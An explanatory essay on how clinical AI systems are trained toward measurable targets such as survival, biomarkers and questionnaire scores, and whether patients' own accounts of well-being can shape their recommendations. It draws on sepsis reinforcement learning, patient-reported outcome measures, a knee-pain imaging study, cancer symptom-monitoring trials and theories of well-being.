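# Patients' own accounts of well-being and clinical AI that optimises measurable outcomes

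## What clinical AI optimises and what patients report

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses medical data to detect disease, predict what will happen to a patient or recommend a treatment. Designers build each system around something they can measure, such as survival at 90 days, blood sugar, a return to hospital within a month or the score on a questionnaire. A patient's account is what they say, in their own terms, about how their life is going and what matters in it, and it may match none of these measurements. A man with heart failure may say that he can put up with the breathlessness but misses having his grandchildren to stay. Whether such accounts can be preserved when software optimises measurable outcomes is a question for medical ethics as well as engineering, and it raises a much older philosophical dispute about what makes a life go well.

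### How a system gets its target

Most clinical AI learns from the records of past patients. To build a system that predicts, the designer picks a label, meaning the entry in each record that the system has to guess: whether the patient died, for instance. A training procedure compares the guesses with the labels and adjusts the system's internal settings, over and over, to shrink the average error. Written out, the procedure looks for the settings $\theta$ that minimise

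$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the information that goes in about patient $i$, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the system's guess, $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong guess. This average is the system's objective function, the general name for any quantity that designers train or set a system to make as large or as small as possible. Systems that recommend treatments often use reinforcement learning instead. There the designer attaches a number, the reward, to what happens to the patient, and the procedure searches for the treatment rule with the highest expected total.

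Information in neither $x$ nor $y$ has no influence on the fit. Suppose two patients have identical charts and both survive, but one is grateful and the other wishes the doctors had stopped. The formula treats them as identical cases. It also matters whether information enters as $x$ or as $y$. If $y$ is death, a designer could include a patient's entire diary in $x$, and the model would use it only to predict death more accurately. The patient's words would affect the prediction, but the prediction would still be judged only by whether the patient died.

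Even a short equation involves choices of this kind. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses the formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The formula's makers aimed for accuracy, judged against a more laborious direct measurement. Until 2021 guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, because the adjustment improved accuracy by that standard. In 2020 major hospitals began to object, partly because the adjustment could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant. The formula's makers had not set out to minimise such delays. A national task force eventually recommended a formula without race.

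### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a well-known example of a system that learns from a reward. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree widely about how much of each to give.

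The researchers took 17,083 admissions from a Boston hospital and cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. Each block held 48 variables, among them age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the drugs given. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 "states" of similar patients. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors made 25 possible actions, and the researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another. They then placed a single reward at the end of each stay: +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The value of being in state $s$ while following a treatment rule $\pi$ is

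$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

where $T$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, $R$ is the reward on arrival and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a late death costs nearly as much as an early one. The program started from a random rule and improved it until no change of dose in any state raised the value.

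Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the AI's rule on 79,073 further admissions from 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The AI's rule would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. But no doctor had treated a patient on the system's advice. The estimates come from reweighting old records, and patients whose doses matched may have differed from the others in ways that the 48 variables didn't capture.

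Only survival earns the reward, so a patient who goes home to an ordinary life and one who is alive in a nursing home, unable to speak, both count for +100. The researchers also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, reasoning that decisions in such cases no longer aim at survival and would have distorted what the system learned. That was sensible given the purpose, but it also removed from the data the people for whom survival had stopped being the aim, whether or not they had any say in it.

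*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) examines what can happen when such patients stay in the data. Ren and Liao trained one model to imitate doctors' doses in the same Boston database, then raised the lactate value in each patient's record and left everything else unchanged. High lactate is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment as it rises. The imitating model instead cut treatment to about 15% below its starting level, then partly restored it at the most extreme values. Ren and Liao attribute this to the many dying patients whose doctors had moved to comfort care and stopped the drugs. The records don't label the goal of care, so on their account the model learned withdrawal as though it were therapy. This explanation is an inference, because confirming it would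 require the missing labels. The imitating model had looked excellent by the usual measure of error, scoring 0.0098 against 0.0742 for a second model whose doses rose steadily with lactate.

Ren and Liao prefer the second model, which is the right choice for a patient who wants every chance of survival. But a steady increase in drugs is wrong for a patient who has chosen comfort, and neither model has an input that distinguishes the two patients.

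### Since 2018

Jeter et al. (2019) were among the early critics of the claims made for the AI Clinician, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The software's makers later tested it in British hospitals. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, the first study ran in "shadow mode", with off-duty clinicians looking at batches of patient data. The second was to run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Another copy of the registration, also titled *AI Clinician XP2* and retrieved in June 2026, lists a planned enrolment of 64, a status of "unknown" and a last update in February 2023.

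Later systems use rewards with more components. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose, each weighted by a coefficient the researchers had fixed beforehand. Across the external hospitals, the resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose care agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This evidence is also observational, though the researchers ran several checks for confounding and repeated the analysis with the parts of the reward weighted equally.

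Bodily measurements are added to the reward because survival alone is a weak statistical signal of which doses were good. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment. *medR* (2026), a study of how to design such rewards, removes survival from the reward entirely, using immediate physiology as a stand-in and mortality only to check the result. This change has made training easier, but it has also moved the target from survival, which most patients would name among their aims, to quantities that no patient can feel directly.

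Doctors still decide whether to follow an AI recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that an AI system improved on the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 sepsis patients but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave six such cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. This suggests that doctors can correct a poor target to some degree. But these cases were complex because of conflicting clinical information and other illnesses, so the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would correct as readily for something a patient had told them. Most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated, according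 to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of September 2026.

### Kinds of target

Sepsis systems use two of the four usual kinds of target, biomarkers and events. Biomarkers are measurements of the body, such as lactate, blood pressure or the blood sugar that an insulin-dosing system is designed to keep within a range. When a biomarker stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives, researchers call it a surrogate outcome. Events happen to a patient on a particular date, such as a death, a stroke or a readmission.

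Cost and use of services make up another group of measures, which designers and evaluators often mix with events. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, describes work by Burdick and colleagues that linked the use of a sepsis-prediction algorithm to fewer deaths in hospital, fewer readmissions within 30 days and shorter stays. Length of stay matters to patients and hospital managers for different reasons. A health system might also train a model to predict next year's spending so that it can choose patients for extra nursing support. Spending is then a proxy, or measurable substitute, for how ill people are, and proxies can fail to track what they stand for.

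Questionnaire scores are the only targets based on what patients say. An app for depression might adjust its exercises to lower the user's score on a standard list of symptoms. Doctors call this kind of standard questionnaire a patient-reported outcome measure (PROM). It turns a patient's answers about symptoms, function or quality of life into a score, but someone else has chosen the questions.

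Hospitals already record most biomarkers, events and costs routinely, which partly explains why they are popular targets. Emah and Bennett (2025), in *Algorithmic emergence?*, argue that health AI concentrates on the parts of medicine that suit computation, and that the investment then strengthens those parts while stripping the qualitative detail of care from its context. They make a conceptual argument about the British health system and do not measure the effect. The history of sepsis rewards fits their argument, since the additions after 2018 were quantities that intensive care monitors and laboratories already produce.

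### A student with epilepsy

Intensive care patients are often too ill to say much, so an example from epilepsy treatment better shows what a patient's account adds. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) complain that existing methods for planning a course of treatment fix one metric in advance, such as survival time or tumour response. They imagine a university student with epilepsy. A stronger drug regime controls his seizures well enough for him to drive, but it clouds his thinking. Less medication leaves his mind clear but raises his risk of seizures, so he has to give up driving. While he lives in a city and has coursework to do, he chooses less medication. Later he moves to the suburbs, where life without a car is hard, and he chooses the stronger regime.

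The student's account can take at least three forms. He may report a state, such as how many seizures he had this month or how hard he found it to follow a lecture. He may express a preference between outcomes, such as that he would rather stop driving than lose his concentration. Or he may tell a story that connects events and gives them meaning within his life, which scholars of medicine call an illness narrative. For example, he might say that his first seizure came just after he left home, so having his parents drive him around again feels like losing the independence he had just gained.

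These forms can change independently. After the move, the student's seizures and his foggy head on the stronger drug may be the same as before, so a record of his states would show no change even though his preference has reversed. His preference alone doesn't explain why it reversed, which a doctor would want to know before judging how long it is likely to last.

Preservation also has several senses. In the weakest, the student would read his notes and agree that they record what he said. A more demanding sense requires the account to change what the system recommends. A chart can contain the sentence "values mental clarity" while the software still ranks drugs by seizure control, so the account is recorded but has no effect on treatment. Conversely, the student could move a slider from "driving" to "thinking" and get a different drug without anyone recording his reasons. In a third sense,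 the patient can correct how others interpret the account. If the software still relies on answers the student gave in the city, he needs to be able to find this out and correct it. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a claim that a technology "preserves the patient's voice" means little unless its author specifies the standard.

### Three theories of well-being

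The weight that the student's account deserves depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism holds that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, broadly understood to include enjoyment, boredom and dread. On this view, nobody is better placed than the student to tell whether he feels foggy or frightened today. But he and his doctor can both be wrong about his future feelings, such as whether he will enjoy next year more with a car or with a clear head.

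According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The patient has the most authority under these theories. If the student wants clear thinking more than driving, then clear thinking is better for him, and a doctor who disagrees is wrong about what is good for him. But people can want things because of false beliefs, so many defenders count only the desires a person would have if well informed, which gives some authority to whoever has the information. Patients also don't always know whether their desires have been fulfilled. For example, someone who wants to be free of seizures may still have them in his sleep without noticing.

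According to objective-list theories, certain things, commonly including knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. A contented patient can therefore be badly off, and the patient's account is evidence about well-being that other evidence may outweigh. But if the list includes autonomy, making their own choice is itself good for the patient. If a doctor overrode the student for the sake of his degree, the student would gain in achievement but lose in autonomy, and an objective-list theorist would have to weigh the gain against the loss.

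### Shared decision-making and the four positions

Clinicians already use shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together based on evidence about the options and what the patient values. It suits preference-sensitive decisions, where the best choice between medically reasonable options depends on the patient's values, such as the student's choice of drug. The doctor does more than present facts and leave the patient to choose. In *What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe reviews the objections to that fact-provider model: doctors cannot keep value judgements out of the facts they present, and patients do not always have fixed values or choose in line with the values they have. He proposes that the two deliberate as equals, with the doctor an authority on values to do with health and the patient an authority on their own values.

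Ben-Moshe's example is Diane, a leukaemia patient whose doctor, Timothy Quill, published an account of her case. She refused treatment that offered her a 25% chance of survival. Quill expected her to change her mind, but after discussing it with her several times he came to think that the decision was right for her. On the AI Clinician's reward scale, ignoring the discount, treatment scores 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 100 = −50, while refusal scores −100 if death is then certain. The reward has no term for anything Diane told Quill, so treatment scores higher whatever she said.

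Zhong and Wang cite studies that link patients' involvement in decisions to higher satisfaction and better quality of life. They add that doctors have struggled to put shared decision-making into practice, partly because patients' preferences are hard to quantify and incorporate. There are four main positions on whether software can do better and whether it should try. The first is that a system should aim to improve the scores patients give to their own symptoms and lives. The second is that a system should predict what each treatment is likely to do, and the patient's priorities should determine which predicted outcome is best. The third is that a patient's story of illness cannot be reduced to scores and weights, because they lose the connections that give the story its meaning, so someone has to listen to it and answer it. The fourth is that the patient's account is not the final word,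 because people can be mistaken about their condition, their future feelings and even their own good.

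## The case for making patients' reports the target

If software optimises whatever its designers measure, an obvious remedy is to measure what patients say. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this case for medical AI in *Embedding patient-reported outcomes at the heart of artificial intelligence health-care technologies*, pointing out that developers usually train and test their systems against clinicians' judgements rather than what happened to the patients. A system that matches clinicians' judgements also learns to miss what clinicians miss, which may be a lot. According to Basch, Charlot and Dueck (2020), in *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems*, many studies have found that cancer teams fail to detect up to half of their patients' symptoms.

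Cruz Rivera and colleagues describe three ways to use patients' reports in clinical AI. The reports can be an input to the model. One project used symptom reports from only 34 cancer patients to predict the side effects of immunotherapy. They can also be the output that the model learns to predict. A pilot system for knee replacement predicts whether a patient will notice an improvement after surgery, so that a surgeon can tell them how similar patients fared. Finally, researchers can use reports to evaluate an AI system, whatever it was built to predict. One trial gives people AI-guided exercise plans after hip or knee surgery and measures their quality of life as well as their gait.

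A report used only as an input, like the diary in a model that predicts death, doesn't change what counts as a good result, so the case for patients' reports rests mainly on the other two uses. The case is strong for symptoms such as pain and nausea, because no scan or blood test detects them directly and the alternative is somebody else's guess. Cruz Rivera and colleagues add that questionnaires compare well in precision with many "objective" clinical measures, though some doctors remain sceptical.

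### How a questionnaire becomes a score

To make a PROM, researchers usually begin by interviewing patients about what the condition does to them until the interviews stop raising new topics. They turn the topics into questions, called items, each with a fixed set of answers. Then they try the draft on other patients, who explain aloud what they take each question to mean, and they reword or drop the items that people misread.

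Next they give the draft to a larger group and study the pattern of answers. Answers to items that belong on the same scale should rise and fall together. People whose health is stable should score about the same a week or two later, and people who have clearly improved should score better. Items that fail these checks are usually dropped.

The scoring rule comes last. The pain scale of the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), for example, has nine items, one on how often the knee hurts and eight on how much it hurts during activities such as climbing stairs or lying in bed. Each answer $a_k$ counts from 0 for no pain to 4 for extreme pain, and the score is

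$$100-\frac{100}{36}\sum_{k=1}^{9}a_k$$

so 100 means no pain and 0 means the worst possible. Moving one answer by one step changes the score by about 2.8 points. Every item has the same weight, which means that a patient whose knee keeps her awake and one whose knee hurts only on the stairs can have the same score.

A change of 2.8 points might mean nothing to the patient, so researchers also estimate the smallest change that matters. A common method is to ask patients after treatment whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better. The average change in score among those who answer "a little better" becomes the threshold. Researchers can also compare one questionnaire with another. *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening*, a study of symptom questions for cancer patients, used weekly ratings of seven symptoms and a broader quality-of-life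 questionnaire completed at the start and after three months. Such a threshold comes from patients, but it summarises a group, and a particular patient may care about a smaller change or not mind a larger one.

Designers also have to choose between general questionnaires and ones written for a single disease. A general questionnaire allows comparisons between conditions, such as arthritis and heart failure, that a disease-specific one doesn't. But it can miss changes that matter in one disease, which a specific questionnaire should pick up.

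### From EQ-5D answers to a health utility

EQ-5D, the best-known general questionnaire, has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, each question has five possible answers, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes $5^5 = 3125$ possible health states.

Economists give each health state a single number, called a health utility, by asking members of the general public to imagine living in some of these states. In a time trade-off, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in the imagined state. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years with severe pain, the utility of that state is 7/10, or 0.7. In a standard gamble, which Yu and colleagues also describe, the person chooses between the imagined state for certain and a gamble with probability $p$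 of normal health and $1-p$ of death. The interviewer varies $p$ until the person has no preference, and that value of $p$ is the utility.

Nobody can value thousands of states in one sitting, so researchers fit a statistical model to the answers. In its simplest form it gives

$$u = 1-\sum_{k=1}^{5} d_k(l_k)$$

where $l_k$ is the patient's answer to question $k$ and $d_k(l_k)$ is the amount that the public's choices imply should come off for it. If moderate trouble with usual activities costs 0.08 and slight anxiety costs 0.06 (invented figures), a patient with both and no other problem has a utility of 0.86. Some severe states come out below zero, meaning that the public judged them worse than death.

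The deductions applied to the patient's answers in this calculation came from strangers. Yu and colleagues note that an individual's utility may differ from the group's, and that applying the group's number to individuals raises a question of autonomy. Using the group's number avoids the long process of asking each patient, and it gives a public health service the single scale it needs to compare treatments for different diseases. These reasons support using the number to share out a budget, but they apply less well to choosing a drug for one person.

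EQ-5D's mobility question is about walking, so it doesn't capture the loss of the epileptic student's car. None of the five questions is about clear thinking. He could report both problems only as trouble with "usual activities", and he might give the same answer on either drug regime. Software that maximised his EQ-5D utility would then rank the two regimes as equal, although he firmly prefers one. EQ-5D also includes a separate scale from 0 to 100 on which patients rate their overall health for themselves, but it doesn't record the reasons for their rating.

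Even so, EQ-5D would improve on many existing rewards. The AI Clinician, for example, received the same reward for every patient who survived. Survivors' rewards would have differed if they had been calculated by multiplying each patient's EQ-5D utility by the time spent in that health state.

### Pain reports and knee X-rays

The best evidence that a model can learn something new from patients' reports comes from a study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021), which Cruz Rivera and colleagues cite as an example of using a report as the model's output. Pierson and colleagues wanted to explain a difference in pain from osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally damaged. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more,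 or the standard grades miss damage that causes pain. Doctors developed these Kellgren–Lawrence grades, which run from 0 to 4, decades ago in white British populations.

Pierson's team used data on 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Each had X-rays and KOOS pain scores at up to five visits over four years. The median Black patient reported worse pain than 75% of the other patients, and the average gap between the groups was 10.6 points.

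The researchers trained a neural network, a type of model that can learn from raw images, on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients. For each knee the training procedure reduced

$$(Y-\hat Y)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}(C_j-\hat C_j)^2$$

where $Y$ is the pain score the patient reported, $\hat Y$ is the network's prediction, and the $C_j$ are 19 features that radiologists had graded. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the radiologists' grades matter. Radiologists therefore still contributed to the training, but pain was the main target, and the team chose between versions of the network by their error on pain alone. At the time of prediction the network received only the X-ray.

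The team then tested the network on 1,295 other patients and measured how much of the racial gap remained between patients with the same severity score. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap from 10.6 points to 9.7, so the grades explained 9% of it (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction explained 43% of it (33% to 56%). The prediction also explained 32% of the gap between lower-income patients and others, compared with 16% for the grades, and 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8%.

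The network's predictions also tracked pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which suggests that it was not just recognising a patient's race from the image and predicting pain from that. The predictions also identified people whose pain later got worse. Networks trained on diverse samples reduced the racial gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large sample without Black patients.

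This is an impressive result for the first position. Patients had been reporting the pain all along, and by treating their reports as the thing to explain, researchers found signs in the knee that the accepted measure had missed. The finding could also affect treatment, because patients with worse X-ray grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the usual grade, along with severe pain, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. The team called this estimate speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide, and said the results needed checking in other populations. They also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using.

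The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grades. That is enough to study a difference between groups, but it leaves most of the difference between individuals unexplained. If a clinic treated the predicted score as the patient's "real" pain, someone in agony whose X-ray produced a low score would be worse off than if the doctor had asked. A model trained on patients' reports can therefore help patients as a group to be believed and still give doctors a new reason to disbelieve one of them. The score was proposed as an aid to clinicians, and the safest use is to treat a high score as support for a complaint of pain, but never to dismiss a complaint because the score is low.

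### Symptom reports in cancer care

Ethan Basch, an oncologist now at the University of North Carolina, led two large trials in cancer care that tested whether anything improves when clinicians receive regular reports from patients. Neither trial tested AI.

The first trial took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and enrolled 766 people on chemotherapy for advanced cancer. *Electronic Systems for Patients to Report and Manage Side Effects*, a review, describes its design. The trial assigned 441 patients to report their symptoms through a website and 325 to usual care. Patients who were used to computers could report from home, and the others reported at the clinic. If a symptom worsened by two points or reached a set severity, the software emailed a nurse. Nurses and doctors also received a printed record at each visit. The researchers didn't tell them how to respond.

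The main outcome, the EQ-5D score, fell by 1.4 points in the reporting group and 7.1 points under usual care, according to *Effectiveness of Nurse-Led Digital Health Interventions on Symptom Management*, a 2026 review. *Remote Oncology Care* reports that quality of life improved for 34% of the reporting group and 18% of the usual-care group, while 34% and 41% respectively visited an emergency department. After a year, 75% of the reporting group were alive, compared with 69% under usual care, according to *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*. With each month weighted by its quality, average survival was 8.7 months compared with 8.0.

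The trial became famous for its longer follow-up. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) found that median overall survival was 31.2 months with reporting and 26.0 months without it. The questionnaire seemed to add about five months, which would be a good result for a cancer drug.

Other evidence on survival was mixed. One trial in the 2024 review found a seven-month gain (hazard ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.67). Another found no significant difference, but its interval was so wide (0.07 to 1.99) that it could hardly settle the question. A 2022 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening on the Survival of People*, found the evidence insufficient and noted that Basch's second trial, PRO-TECT, was still to come.

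Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025) reported the final results of the PRO-TECT trial in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*. The trial enrolled 1,191 people with metastatic cancer at 52 community cancer practices across the United States. It randomised practices rather than individuals, so all patients at a practice received the same kind of care. At half of the practices, patients completed a weekly survey, and severe or worsening symptoms triggered an alert to the care team. Survival was the main outcome, and it did not differ between the groups (UNC, *home based monitoring improves quality of life*, 2025). But patients who reported their symptoms went longer before their first emergency visit, according to HealthDay's *Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring Aids Cancer Treatment Outcomes* (2025). An earlier analysis had found that their quality-of-life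 scores were about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after three months.

PRO-TECT deserves more weight on survival. It was larger, it ran in ordinary clinics, and its researchers had chosen survival as the main outcome beforehand. The New York trial took place at one specialist hospital, and its main outcome was quality of life. Both results may still be correct. All the New York patients were having chemotherapy, while many in PRO-TECT could have been on newer targeted drugs or immunotherapy, and early warning of side effects may matter more with some treatments than others.

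The benefit for daily life is better supported, but it is modest and doesn't appear in every trial. The 2026 review included six trials of digital support that measured quality of life. Four found an advantage and two found no difference between groups. In one of the four, patients' physical and functional scores improved but their emotional and social scores did not.

Supporters of self-reporting emphasised the five extra months of survival, which is understandable but slightly odd. If patients' own reports are the right measure of success, PRO-TECT succeeded even though its patients did not live longer. The trials support the claim that patients know things their doctors don't, and that passing these on can improve care. They don't show that software should maximise the scores, because nobody was training the nurses to do that. A nurse who received an alert could phone the patient and ask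 what was wrong.

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) tested psychological therapy for chronic pain in 278 people. In one group, a reinforcement-learning program used patients' feedback on how they were doing to adjust the type and length of their sessions. The other group had ten standard telephone sessions with a therapist. Patients in the first group improved at least about as much in pain-related disability, with less than half the therapist time. So a learning system can use what patients report to decide who needs more care, at least when the choice is between longer and shorter sessions of a safe therapy.

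### How often AI studies ask patients

Most trials of AI in health still don't include outcomes that patients rate themselves. Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023), in *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence*, searched the American trial registry up to September 2022 and found 627 such trials, of which 152 (24%) had at least one patient-rated outcome. That share is close to the 27% in an earlier count of registered trials of every kind, but it includes ratings of how easy the technology was to use, so it overstates how many trials measured patients' well-being. Only 77 trials (12%) used a patient-rated measure as a main outcome.

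About half of the trials of AI for treatment included a patient-rated measure, compared with 6% of the trials of AI for diagnosis. This difference is partly reasonable, since a program that spots polyps during a colonoscopy has little direct effect on how anyone feels that week. The design of the systems is more telling. Patients' reports were an input in 24 of the 627, and only two of those also predicted a report. None of the others predicted one, so the knee study's approach had barely reached clinical trials.

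The count ends before the recent growth in medical AI, but reviews of single fields suggest that the gap persists. In *Artificial intelligence and patient reported outcomes in ophthalmology*, Tran, Kandel and colleagues (2026) found 50 articles on AI in eye care that used a patient-reported outcome, and the number rose rapidly from 2020 to 2024. Only 14 of the articles tested an intervention.

Palliative care ought to be the exception, since its purpose is to improve life for people whose illness doctors cannot cure. In *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026) found 15 studies of AI being used or tested in this field. All 15 reported measures of the quality of care, such as the accuracy of predictions or the number of referrals. Two measured quality of life directly. One tested an app for cancer pain in 112 people.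 Average pain was lower with the app (2.99 out of 10, compared with 4.05), but quality-of-life scores did not differ, although the review's abstract lists quality of life among the gains. The other estimated quality of life from smartwatch data but did not compare the AI's effect on patients with that of usual care.

The smartwatch study shows how making patients' reports the target can make it attractive to predict what patients would say instead of asking them, because collecting reports is laborious. Cruz Rivera and colleagues describe collections of patient reports as scattered, mostly small and often unrepresentative, and they want hospitals to gather reports as part of routine care. Until hospitals do, a model trained on these collections learns mainly from people who were well enough and willing to fill in a form.

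### Who chose the questions?

Even a complete set of answers is open to the objection that someone else wrote the questions. In the knee study, for example, the researchers followed a common convention and counted a KOOS score of 86.1 or less as "severe pain". A patient who answers "mild" to five questions and reports no pain on the other four scores 86.1, so she falls into that category without ever having called her pain severe. The label comes from the people who set the threshold, and developers could easily build it into software without noticing.

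Supporters of PROMs have answered this partly by giving patients a say in the design. Cruz Rivera and colleagues advise researchers to involve patients when choosing a questionnaire and to check that it suits the people who will answer it. In PRO-TECT, patients with cancer helped to select the symptoms for the weekly survey. *Artificial intelligence and science of patient input*, which gives the perspective of people with multiple sclerosis, calls for AI to be developed with patients and not merely applied to them. But Peerawong and colleagues found no participatory design in any of their 15 studies.

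Co-design makes it less likely that a questionnaire omits something most patients care about. But the patients on a design panel are still choosing for other patients, and someone with an unusual priority may find no question about it. Individualised measures go further by letting each patient name the topics. The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, which psychologists in Ireland developed, asks people to name the five areas of life that matter most to them. They rate how each is going from 0 to 100 and divide 100 points of importance among the five. The score is

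$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{w_i}{100}\,r_i$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of area $i$ and $r_i$ its rating. With invented numbers, the student with epilepsy might answer like this:

| Area of life | Importance, in the city | Importance, in the suburbs | Rating on less medication | Rating on the stronger regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Getting around | 10 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
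| Friends | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Family | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Money | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

In the city, he scores 67 on less medication and 56 on the stronger regime. After the move, he scores 59 on less medication and 66 on the stronger regime. The scores reflect the change of mind that EQ-5D might miss, and a system optimising this measure would recommend a different drug.

The reply answers the objection well, but it makes the score harder to use as a training target. A model learns by comparing patients, and two people who both score 67 may have nothing else in common. The student's score on less medication also dropped from 67 to 59, though his ratings did not change, because what mattered to him had changed (one form of response shift). A system given only the total would wrongly record that the drug had become less effective.

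Weinfurt and Reeve (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, suggest another way to combine personal meaning with comparable scores. They argue that fixed questions can be ambiguous, whereas a trained interviewer can adapt the wording and check what an answer meant. There are too few human interviewers to do this for everyone, so Weinfurt and Reeve propose that generative AI conduct the interviews. If the software interprets free speech faithfully, a patient could correct a misunderstanding before it became a score, which a tick-box form doesn't allow.

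## The case for letting patients weigh the outcomes

The individualised questionnaire reflected the epileptic student's change of mind because he decided how much each area of his life counted. The second position gives patients the same power over the choice of treatment. A system predicts the results, and patients rank them by their own priorities. Designers can still train the system on outcomes that hospitals record, and they don't need a single score that means the same thing for everyone.

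This idea is older than machine learning. Decision analysts have studied medical choices since the 1950s, and as Yu and colleagues explain, they keep the chance of an outcome apart from its value to the person concerned. The expected utility of an option $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that the option leads to outcome $o$ and $u(o)$ is how good that outcome would be for the patient. On the second position, AI should supply $P$ and the patient should supply $u$.

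Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than most of his classmates. His growth-hormone level is slightly low by American standards and normal by those of many other countries. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, and might add two centimetres or nothing. Better data could show how likely the extra height is but not whether it is worth two years of injections, and the boy, his doctor and his insurer may all answer that differently. They gave the same case to GPT-4, a language model, and told it to respond as the doctor, then as the insurer, then as the parents. A family given only a recommendation can't tell whose values it depends on.

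Keeping forecasts separate from values also makes mistakes easier to find. Researchers can check a forecast against what happened to patients and correct it without changing anyone's values. If a patient and a doctor disagree, they can work out whether they expect different results or want different things.

### Watson for Oncology

The best-known demand that clinical AI should work this way is in *Computer knows best?* (2019), by Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne. She was writing about Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to help doctors choose cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it. The software extracted details from a patient's record, searched journals and textbooks, and listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Doctors could open the supporting literature and look up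 side effects.

The order of the list came from statistics on disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. McDougall describes the underlying value as maximising lifespan, although a treatment can delay a cancer's return without lengthening life. She objected that the ranking used the same value for a patient who wanted every possible month and one who wanted no more chemotherapy. She also objected that nothing on the screen marked the ranking as a value judgement, so doctors and patients might take it for the answer to a purely medical question.

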